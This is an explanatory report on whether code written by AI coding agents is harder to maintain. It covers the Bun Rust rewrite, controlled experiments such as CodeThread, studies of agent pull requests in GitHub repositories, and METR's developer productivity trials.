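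The agents first worked from compiler errors, which showed precisely what to repair, and then from Bun's existing test suite. By May 9, the Rust version passed 99.8% of the tests, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. Sumner still thought there was a "very high chance" that he would throw it all away, but he merged it on May 14 (Machine Herald, 2026).

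The agents still had work to do after the code passed its tests. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe", which switches off some of the compiler's memory checks, so each such block reduces the benefit of using Rust. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's history, counts 255 commits in a campaign to remove unsafe blocks. Other agents searched for different kinds of risky code or worked on the program's speed.

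The final change had 6,755 commits and 1,009,257 lines, nearly twice as many lines as the Zig original. The extra lines aren't necessarily bloat, because one language can need more lines than another for the same job, and the total may include more than the translation. But the size of the change limits how much of it people can have checked. One person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. Sumner planned and directed the work, and AI agents did most of the line-by-line review.

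The agents were still much faster. *The Rustification of Bun* reports that the whole project took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a full year. If that team had three engineers, each working 2,000 hours at METR's rate of $150 an hour, it would have cost $900,000, more than five times as much. Sumner's own time should be added to the agents' cost, but eleven days of it would not change the result much.

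His experience may be harder to replace. He had worked on Bun for five years and knew which parts were likely to go wrong, so the port he supervised doesn't show that agents could have managed without an expert maintainer.

Translating a program is also easier for agents than the tasks in SlopCodeBench. The old program defines what the new one should do, and agents can keep much of its structure. They don't have to guess which features will come next, which was the hard part of the code-search problem.

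Anthropic soon began using the Rust version of Bun in Claude Code. On July 19, Willison found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun inside the installed version of Claude Code and concluded that the new code was running on millions of devices. Bun had so far released the Rust version to its other users only as a "canary", an early release for people willing to test it.

Use on that scale is a tougher test than any benchmark, and users would probably have found a serious fault in an everyday feature quickly. Rare crashes can take longer to appear, and two months is too short to show how easily the Bun team can repair and extend a million lines of code that its members did not write.

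## Experiments on building further on agent-written code

Nobody wrote a Rust version of Bun by hand, so the agents' code can't be compared with a human version. An experiment can include both a human and an agent version of the same code and give the same programmer the same follow-on task on each. Researchers at New York University and Carnegie Mellon University did this in June 2026 in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using agents for the follow-on tasks.

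### How CodeThread turns one task into two

Their framework, CodeThread, starts from a task in SWE-bench or a similar benchmark. The researchers delete the code inside the relevant functions, keeping only the names and inputs. A language model then describes what the missing code did. For `_cstack`, a function in the astronomy library Astropy, the description covers the inputs, the result, possible errors, edge cases and the steps to follow.

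An agent uses this description to rewrite the few missing functions, which gives two versions of the project, the original and the one with the agent's code. The same agent then works on the benchmark's original issue once in each version, and an attempt succeeds if it passes the benchmark's tests.

To ensure a fair start, the researchers keep only the agent's versions that pass every test the original code passed and fail the tests for the follow-on task. If a version passed the follow-on tests, the agent would already have done the later work.

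The second condition slightly favours the human code. In a bug-fix task, the original function contains the bug, so if an agent happens to write the function without it, the filter removes a task in which the agent's version is better. The first condition favours the agents because it removes every task in which their first version broke something. The researchers accept that the filter may bias the selection, but they write that it keeps a large majority of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, though, only 186 to 233 of the 441 tasks remained, depending on the model.

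### Success rates on the two versions

CodeThread uses 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual contain bug fixes, and FeatBench contains new features. SWE-bench Pro contains both, along with refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

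The main comparison uses only the 406 tasks on which all four models passed the filter. Each cell below gives the success rate on the human version, then on the agent's version.

| Benchmark (tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | 71.7% → 66.7% | 62.6% → 61.6% | 65.7% → 62.6% | 74.7% → 68.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | 53.1% → 50.0% | 46.9% → 50.0% | 62.5% → 59.4% | 65.6% → 62.5% |
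| SWE-bench Pro (259) | 46.3% → 38.6% | 39.0% → 39.8% | 45.2% → 32.0% | 43.6% → 36.7% |
| FeatBench (16) | 50.0% → 56.2% | 56.2% → 43.8% | 62.5% → 56.2% | 56.2% → 56.2% |

On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 120 of the 259 tasks when it started from human-written code and 100 when it started from its own code. MiniMax M2.5's solve rate fell by about as much. GLM 4.7 had the largest fall in the table, 13.1 percentage points, while GPT-5 did very slightly better on its own code.

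Success rates fell in 12 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark. The exceptions were GPT-5, which gained 3.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 0.8 on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gained 6.2 on FeatBench, and MiniMax M2.5, which scored the same on both versions of FeatBench. Across all 406 tasks and four models, the average fall was 5.5 points.

The drop in success also seemed to depend on the type of task. Averaged over the models, it was 4.05 points on bug fixes, 6.25 on new features and 8.21 on refactoring. The refactoring figure comes from only 70 tasks, and GPT-5 did better on its own code on those tasks as well.

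Many of these differences are too small to interpret individually. Each agent ran once per task and version, and an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with the same code. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench is a difference of two tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain is a difference of one.

The overall pattern is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also looked at every task that each model had completed, roughly 2,500 comparisons. The two versions led to different outcomes in 454 of them. The agent succeeded only on the human-written version in 292 of those cases (64.3%) and only on the agent-written version in the other 162, whereas chance alone would have split them about evenly.

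### What set the failures apart

To find out what distinguished the 292 cases from the 162, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the 405 cases with complete data. The regression estimates how much each feature changes the odds that the human version was the one that worked. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature has no effect, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the odds.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
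|---|---|---|
| Agent's first version has higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Agent's first version has more nested logic (cognitive complexity) | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
| Agent's first version has more lines | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Agent's first version changes input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
| Follow-on patch is longer on the agent's version | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |
| Task is easier for the other models | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 |

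The complexity and length of the agent's first version barely predicted which version would work. The intervals are wide enough to allow a moderate effect in either direction, but SlopCodeBench's erosion measure also predicted later success poorly.

Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors were more informative. If the odds were otherwise even, such a change would raise the chance that only the human version worked from 50% to about 65%. The longer follow-on patches are harder to interpret because they come after the first version and may result from problems it caused.

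In one TypeScript project, the agent's first version marked a menu option as disabled, unlike the original code. The existing tests did not detect this. In the follow-on task, the agent copied that setting to a new option, and all nine tests failed because clicking the option did not open a dialog box. In another project, the original function rejected a call with two lists, but the agent's version accepted it. The follow-on patch did not change that function, and a test that checked for the rejection failed.

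A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, classified these changes in behaviour. The researchers checked 50 of its labels by hand and agreed with 48 on whether the change affected input checks or error handling. A second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio, 1.70.

The researchers then asked DeepSeek-V4 Pro whether the changed behaviour had caused the later failure. They gave it 262 cases in which only the human version had worked and the agent's version behaved differently or was not equivalent in some other way. The difference remained after the follow-on patch in 85.9% of these cases, but the model traced the failed test to it in only 54 (20.6%). In 74.4%, the failure seemed unrelated. The full regression also explained little, with a pseudo-R² of 0.069, where 0 means the features don't help at all. Most of the gap between human and agent code therefore remains unexplained.

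### Untidy code or hidden faults

With the menu option and the two lists, the agent's function did something different from the original, and the tests missed it. Better tests might have helped, but cleaner code would not have, because the problem was not really that the code was hard to read or change.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two problems. The study used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, including Claude Code, worked through the sequences using two newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each system attempted the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from its own. Unlike CodeThread, this design has no filter, so an agent has to carry on from its own mistakes.

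Over 1,996 pairs of attempts, the systems' completion rate on the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower when they worked on their own code. The gap appeared with every combination of system and model, and it grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

Pan and colleagues also included a check for chance differences, which CodeThread lacks. Both attempts start the first change from identical code, so any difference between them on that change must be due to chance. The difference was 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

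They then split the pairs by whether the agent's earlier code passed the tests for the earlier changes. In this table, an attempt succeeds only if it completes the new task and passes all the earlier tests.

| Agent's earlier code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

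When the agent's earlier work was sound, its code was as good a starting point as the developers'. After Pan and colleagues removed the few tasks that the earlier work had already solved and those they could not check, the agent's code was 2.7 points ahead (interval −0.5 to +6.1). When only the new task was counted, it was 1.1 points behind (interval −3.8 to +1.6), so a small disadvantage is still possible on that measure.

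Some of the gap in the first row comes from the scoring, which counts a fault left over from an earlier change as a failure again. But the faults also made new work harder. When only the new task was scored, the agents in these pairs succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often starting from agent-written code than from the developers' code.

In one case, an agent had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from text. Its function split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. For the next change, the agent found its own function, reused the same method elsewhere and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead, it followed their method and succeeded.

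The agents could not see the tests they had failed, so they had no direct way to know that anything was wrong. A team that keeps such tests in its project would have found many of these faults before the next change. Some of the failures may not have been faults. In 26% of the cases with inherited failures, the failures involved missing names or functions with the wrong inputs, much as in the `get_annotation` task from SWE-bench Verified. A gap of 4.4 points on the new task remained when Pan and colleagues looked only at code that ran but gave wrong results.

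The developers' code has another advantage in both experiments, because the projects' later code and tests were written to work with it. In a library for reading schedules, the developers had added Python 3 support by defining an alias, a second name for a built-in function, that the whole file could use. The agent had fixed only the places that needed it at the time. Both versions passed the tests for two changes in a row, but later code from the project relied on the alias and broke the agent's version. A developer working with the agent's version would presumably have written that later code differently.

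The models may also have seen the original projects in training. Pan and colleagues reply that this should have given the developers' code an advantage in the second row of the table too, but they found none there.

Their result seems to conflict with CodeThread, in which later work suffered even though the agents' versions had passed the existing tests. One possible reason is the size of the changes. CodeThread's agents rewrote whole functions from a description, so they could easily alter behaviour that no test covers. The changes in Pan and colleagues' benchmark had a median of 17 lines, in projects with a median of 1,744 lines. CodeThread's agents lost most on SWE-bench Pro, where the tasks cover several files. CodeThread also used older models. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to run both designs with the same models.

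The two experiments had largely similar results on measures of code structure. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size and complexity. None predicted when code that passed its tests would make the next task fail, although there were only 36 such failures. Simpler code was, however, associated with more cases in which the agent succeeded only on its own version. A wider set of tests looks more useful than a complexity score for a team deciding which agent-written code to worry about.

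### When people inherit AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which people did the follow-on work. The experiment tested code by programmers who used AI assistants, not code by autonomous agents. The 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes.

In the first phase, one group of developers used AI to add a feature and another did so without AI, which produced 39 AI-assisted solutions and 37 unassisted ones. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. In both phases, only solutions that passed the acceptance tests counted.

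In the first phase, the AI-assisted developers' median time was 30.7% shorter than the others'. The estimated saving was larger for habitual AI users, at 55.9% in the paper's abstract and about 60% in its detailed results. But Borg and colleagues put people who preferred AI in the AI group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Random assignment began only in the second phase.

The developers in the second phase worked about equally well on both kinds of code.

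| Second phase, without AI | Extending AI-assisted code (40 people) | Extending other code (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Own rating of productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The median time was 37 minutes shorter for people who extended AI-assisted code, but the interval runs from 90 minutes shorter to 38 minutes longer. An extra 38 minutes would be about a fifth of the other group's median time, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial slowdown for the next developer.

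A second analysis suggested that code from habitual AI users led to slightly better quality scores, by 0.10 points. The score comes from CodeScene, which employs Borg. It counts known structural problems in code, so it has some of the same limits as the measures that failed to predict anything in CodeThread.

Developers who inherited AI-assisted code made an already complicated function more complicated in 55% of their solutions, compared with 31% in the other group. They also removed such problems more often, in 20% of solutions compared with 9%. Working time did not clearly differ between the groups.

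The second phase had 75 participants, fewer than Borg and colleagues had planned. They had calculated that they needed 128 to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and with 75 they had only a 57% chance. The times were also noisy. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so Borg and colleagues had to rely mostly on those people's own estimates. Others spent a long time setting up their computers or learning the Java tools.

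The task may have been too easy to reveal much. One participant thought the actual code changes had taken less than five minutes. Adding a small search option to a 2,500-line program doesn't require a developer to understand much of the existing code.

### Why the results can differ

In *Echoes of AI*, a person decided what went into the first version. The most common tool was GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed code as the programmer typed, and no participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. Some relied heavily on AI, but one of them, who had 30 years' experience, described constantly telling it to use better practices. A programmer who works like this may catch a wrongly disabled menu option before anyone else works on the code, whereas CodeThread's agents had no such help.

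The experiments also measured different outcomes. CodeThread measured how often the next programmer failed, whereas Borg and colleagues compared how long the work took people who succeeded. Anyone who gave up because the inherited code was too confusing would be missing from their comparison.

The effect that CodeThread found would also be very hard to detect in an experiment with 75 people. If the success rate fell by 5.5 percentage points, about two more of the 40 people who extended AI-assisted code would fail. The human experiment therefore doesn't contradict the agent experiments, even if people and agents have the same difficulties with inherited code.

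Agents and human developers may well have different difficulties when building on existing code. An agent can read a long, repetitive file in seconds, while a person may need an afternoon. But an experienced developer might recognise a strange default that an agent would copy. An experiment in which only agents extend the code therefore can't show how hard the same code would be for people to extend.

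*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) compares how well people understand code they produced with AI and code they wrote themselves. The researchers recruited 38 students, academics and professional developers with at least basic Java skills. The study does not examine how well a colleague who takes over the code later understands it.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which experts extend code written by autonomous agents from 2026, which would provide the most direct evidence on expert maintenance. In such an experiment, maintainers and agents would each write a first version of the same feature, and both versions would go through the same review. Other maintainers of the same project would then each receive one version at random and make a later change to it. That change should be large enough that they have to understand the earlier code, and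 its tests should not depend on names or implementation choices from either version.

Such an experiment would need many people, which is why CodeThread left out human successors. If about half of all attempts succeed, detecting a difference of 5.5 percentage points with 80% probability takes around 1,300 attempts on each version. Comparing working times takes fewer people if the difference is large, but even that can be hard to arrange. In the second phase of *Echoes of AI*, 75 of the 225 volunteers assigned submitted a valid solution.

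## What happens to agents' code in public repositories

Public repositories record what developers did with an agent's code in the months after it was submitted. These developers needed the software to work and could reject, fix or revert the code. Researchers can use this history to see how often developers reverted agents' changes and who maintained the code later.

Public repository records can't show how agents and experts would do on the same work. People choose which tasks agents get, and reviewers remove many bad changes before anyone can track what happens to them.

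Most of the studies use AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 1, 2025. According to *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), AIDev identifies an agent's pull request by signs such as the branch name, the account that opened it or a line naming Claude as co-author. The researchers checked 325 merged examples and found that the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1%. A person had made some of them in 21.8% and all of them in 6.2%, and the rest were unclear. The code these studies attribute to agents therefore often includes a person's repairs.

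### Selection by task and by review

Agents' results look better if agents get mostly routine changes, and review can also hide a difference in quality between agents' code and people's. Suppose that agents and people each submit 100 changes, and that 40 of the agents' changes and 20 of the people's are faulty. Reviewers accept all the sound changes, but they check agents' work more closely, so they reject 90% of the agents' faulty changes and 75% of the people's. Then 4 of the agents' 64 merged changes and 5 of the people's 85 are faulty, which is about 6% for both, although the agents submitted twice as many faulty changes.

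Maintainers seem to refuse agents' work more often than people's. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers and networks. Within the same repository, maintainers merged pull requests from declared agents 10.4 percentage points less often than people's, and those from undeclared agents 4.0 points less often. Across all repositories, however, they merged undeclared agents' pull requests 8.5 points more often than people's, presumably because those agents worked mostly in projects that merge a larger share of all pull requests. A comparison that mixes projects can therefore get even the direction of the difference wrong.

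Rejection does not always mean that the code was bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed clear failures by the agent. It also cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review, but someone may have read the code earlier. Codex's users, for example, normally look over its work before they open a pull request, and the attempts they discard then leave no record.

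### Reverts within 90 days

Obada Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. The pull requests come from 2,807 GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Kraishan followed the merged changes for 90 days.

| Author of the change | Pull requests | Share merged | Share of merged changes reverted | Odds ratio against people (95% interval) |
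|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |

The odds of a revert are the share of changes that developers reverted divided by the share they kept. The odds are 11.5/88.5, or 0.130, for people's changes and 6.1/93.9, or 0.065, for Codex's. Dividing Codex's odds by people's gives the odds ratio of 0.50. The intervals for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code all include 1, so the odds for these agents did not clearly differ from people's.

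Codex's revert rate might be low because it was given easier tasks, or because users discarded its worst attempts before submitting them. Strict review can't explain the low rate, because maintainers merged Codex's pull requests at a higher rate than people's.

The choice of repositories may also affect the comparison. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories, which also contain 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. But the revert comparison includes 17,756 pull requests by Codex, so at least 8,006 of them come from repositories with no human pull requests in the sample. If developers in those repositories rarely revert anything, Codex will look better than it is.

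Kraishan looked for reverts in the messages of later commits to each pull request's most-changed file. This misses cases where developers rewrote the code without calling it a revert. As described, the search could also pick up a revert of some other change to the same file. Even a later fix to the same file may not concern the original pull request. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within 30 days, 22.9% of agents' merged pull requests had a later fix that touched one of the same files, but only 4.5% had one that repaired the pull request itself.

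The agents are also early versions, and the results may not hold for private or little-known projects. Kraishan was the only author, though the code and statistical reports are public for others to check.

### Security patterns and later changes

Kraishan looked for security problems in 8,933 of the pull requests by searching the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript lines they added for suspicious patterns, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's (odds ratio 0.63). Agents were less likely to include passwords and other credentials (0.9% against 2.2%) or commands that run text as code (0.2% against 0.8%).

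A match isn't necessarily a vulnerability, and the search misses faults that depend on how different parts of a program work together. An early version of one pattern flagged ordinary import statements as a security problem and produced about 150 times too many matches before Kraishan corrected it.

Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. A larger change has more places for a match. Per line, the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

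Pull request size also complicates the results on later changes. Kraishan counted the commits to each pull request's most-changed file in the 90 days after the merge, then divided by the number of lines the pull request had changed. The median was 0.5 later commits per 100 lines for Claude Code's pull requests and 5.3 for people's. Copilot and Cursor also had lower rates than people, while Codex and Devin had about the same rate.

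For a pull request of median size, however, those rates come to about 2.5 later commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for people. This is only a rough check because it multiplies medians, but Kraishan also found a negligible difference in the raw number of commits. Claude Code seems to do better mainly because a similar number of commits is divided by many more lines.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) made a similar comparison on a smaller set of AIDev projects. Copilot's code again had fewer later changes than people's code, but no agent's code clearly differed from people's once the analysis accounted for differences between repositories. The study did not repeat the comparison of reverts.

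### Fixes that people have checked

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each later fix concerned the earlier change it was paired with, after testing the model against human judgements. When people rechecked a sample, about 90% of the fixes the model had accepted were correctly matched.

Within 30 days of merging, 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's had a confirmed fix, a difference of roughly one in every 75 merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

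This result makes the agents look worse than Kraishan's does. Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of confirmed fixes here, 5.5% compared with 3.7% for Devin. The two studies covered different projects, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues included only those with at least 500 stars. Developers may also prefer repairing a useful but faulty change to reverting it, so a low revert rate doesn't necessarily mean few faults.

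The ratio of 1.62 may be too high, though. The researchers looked for fixes only among the pull requests in AIDev, which has a sample of people's pull requests but a far larger collection from agents. People wrote most of the fixes to people's code, so the search probably missed more of those fixes than of the fixes to agents' code.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) also suggests that agents' code needs more repairs. Its data run to May 2026, so they include newer agents. Agents' lines lasted about as long as people's, but bug fixes changed them at a 49% higher rate.

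That figure depends on how researchers decide which changes are bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own older data using two methods. The agents' rate was 32% lower than people's when commits were sorted mainly by keywords, and 37% higher when a language model sorted them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### How long agents' lines last

Researchers can measure how long each line of code stays unchanged without having to decide what a change was for. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed the lines from 2,794 merged pull requests for at least five months. When they gave every pull request the same weight, an agent's line was 17% less likely to change at any given moment than a person's line in the same repository. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex. When they gave every line the same weight, the difference was no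 longer significant.

Their later study shows why such choices matter. A single pull request contained 41.7% of all the lines Devin had written. The developers changed few of those lines, so this one pull request made Devin's code look durable.

Rahman and colleagues then ran 88 versions of the analysis, 22 of which compared Devin's code with people's across repositories. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 showed that developers changed Devin's lines sooner. When they accounted for lines in one project often changing together, only 3 did. Comparisons within the same repositories showed no difference for Devin, but they were too imprecise to rule out even a twofold difference. Results were more consistent for agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot. Nearly all versions showed either that these agents' lines lasted longer than people's or that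 there was no difference.

### Files that agents created

In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared 508 files that agents had created with 508 that people had created in the same 100 repositories during the same period. They collected every later commit to these files up to January 31, 2026. They left out Codex because its name does not appear on its commits.

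In the first month, agents' files had about half as many commits as people's. The gap narrowed from the fourth month on, and over the whole period agents' files had 1,543 commits and people's had 1,695, a difference of only 9%. Changes to agents' files also affected a smaller share of each file.

Fewer changes could mean that the code was sound, that nobody used it, or that developers avoided it because they found it hard to understand. Sawada and colleagues raise all these possibilities and warn against treating few changes as proof of quality.

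Agents' files had fewer bug fixes than people's (181 against 284) but more commits that added features (336 against 256). People probably wouldn't add so many features to code that nobody used or wanted to touch, though some of the agents' files may fit that description. The extra features may also have been things the first version should have included. The researchers sorted the commits with an automatic classifier that has a precision of about 78%, and they don't know how important each file was.

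Agents made 16.79% of the later commits to files that agents had created, and people made the rest. The agents' true share could be higher, because commits of agent-written code are counted as human when developers make them under their own names.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent behind a change also wrote 69.6% of its confirmed fixes, which seems to contradict Sawada and colleagues' finding. But they counted only repairs in the first 30 days, and their search probably missed many fixes by people. Sawada and colleagues counted all maintenance over at least six months.

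Timing explains part of the difference for Devin. In Rahman and colleagues' data, Devin changed its own code a median of 2.8 days after the merge. In 14 of the 20 cases they examined, it was still working on the original task or on the next one in a series. Over the full period, people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

A project can give agents only its easy tasks, so what happens to individual changes is weak evidence of how agents affect the whole project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured whole projects before and after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

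One study compared monthly changes in 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with those in 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor. The comparison projects used the same programming languages and were similar in age and recent activity.

Suppose an automatic code checker gives an average of 100 warnings per project in both groups. A few months later, the Cursor projects average 150 and the others average 115. Without Cursor, the first group would probably have risen to 115 too, so the estimated effect is 150/115, an increase of about 30%. This method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. They followed similar trends before the first group adopted Cursor, but no test can prove that they would have continued to do so.

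| Measure | Average change after adoption | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6%, not significant | Up 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Three- to fivefold increase in the first month, gone after two months |
| Warnings from an automatic checker | +30.3% | Persisted |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Persisted |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0%, not significant | – |

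The extra output therefore faded much sooner than the extra complexity. Some of the added warnings and complexity came from having more code. When He and colleagues used a second model that accounted more for growth in the codebase, they found no clear effect on warnings and a complexity increase of about 9%.

More complex code also seemed to slow later work, but it probably wasn't the main reason the early gains from Cursor disappeared. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to increase by about 300% to cancel out those gains. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less.

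The evidence that output rose is stronger than the evidence about quality. Another standard method of estimating the effect also showed more lines added, but it showed 10.5% fewer warnings and 3.8% less complexity, and neither decrease was distinguishable from zero. He et al. prefer their main method because it makes better use of small groups of projects, but they advise caution about the effects on quality.

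The study also covers early tools and mostly small teams. Cursor's agent became the default only in February 2025, and the median project had three contributors. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the results show the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice at the time.

### Why the results look milder than in long-project benchmarks

SlopCodeBench found that agents' code got steadily worse as they extended it, whereas agents' changes in public projects often seem to last about as well as people's. Part of the reason is that the tasks differ. The median pull request from Codex or Devin changed just over 60 lines in an existing project, and somebody had judged the job suitable for an agent. In the benchmark, agents had to design a whole program and keep working on it even when it was going badly.

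People also interrupt the process that makes code worse in the benchmark. A reviewer can reject a copied function before other code depends on it. People make most of the later changes, so an agent rarely has to build on several rounds of its own mistakes. The Cursor study may have found more signs of decline because it includes projects where the agent could work on everything.

The benchmark's tests also detect faults that a public project may take a long time to notice. Kraishan's study counts a fault only if somebody finds it and reverts the change within 90 days. Awkward code may cause no trouble until someone adds a major feature a year later. The files that Sawada and colleagues followed already needed more similar amounts of work from the fourth month.

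Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to compare agents and developers on the same tasks, so that people's choice of tasks doesn't affect the result. They will give agents issues that developers solved before 2021, along with the code as it was before each fix, and analyze both solutions with the same tools. They have registered the plan but not published results. Because the original fixes are old and public, the models may have been trained on some of them. The comparison will also rely on measures such as complexity and duplication, and in CodeThread, complexity barely predicted whether the next change would succeed.

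## Working time saved and the cost of more code

A public repository's history shows which changes developers merged but not how long they worked on them, so researchers have to time similar work with and without AI to find out whether it saves time. In the best-known trial, which METR ran in early 2025, developers took longer with AI. The tools have changed so much since then that this result is mostly of historical interest. METR's attempt to repeat the trial showed how hard it has become to measure the time AI saves.

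### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Most of the developers used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

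Each developer first listed real issues to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each issue, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

The coin toss should divide hard tasks about equally between the two sides, and fixing the tasks beforehand prevents AI from inflating the result. With AI, the developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

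The tasks took 19% longer with AI, after correcting for their difficulty. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI actually took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

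### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of the developers' work in segments of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for answers (4% of their time), and checked and cleaned up the output (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to AI-written code.

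The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably used it where it didn't help. They already knew the code, and the slowdown was greater on issues they knew more about. The projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

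Lack of practice seems a weaker explanation for the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. But with only 16 people, comparisons between subgroups are very noisy. Becker and colleagues also stressed that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

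### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. A minus sign in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial and group | Developers | Estimated change in task time | Confidence interval |
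|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group clearly saved time. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial lacked the tasks where AI helps most.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Others declined to join the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work by hand.

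An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. If the developer submits all ten to the trial, it will show a saving of 20%, from 100 hours to 80. If the developer holds back the two tasks where AI helps most, it will show a saving of 5%.

The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore also be somewhat overstated, though there is no way to tell by how much.

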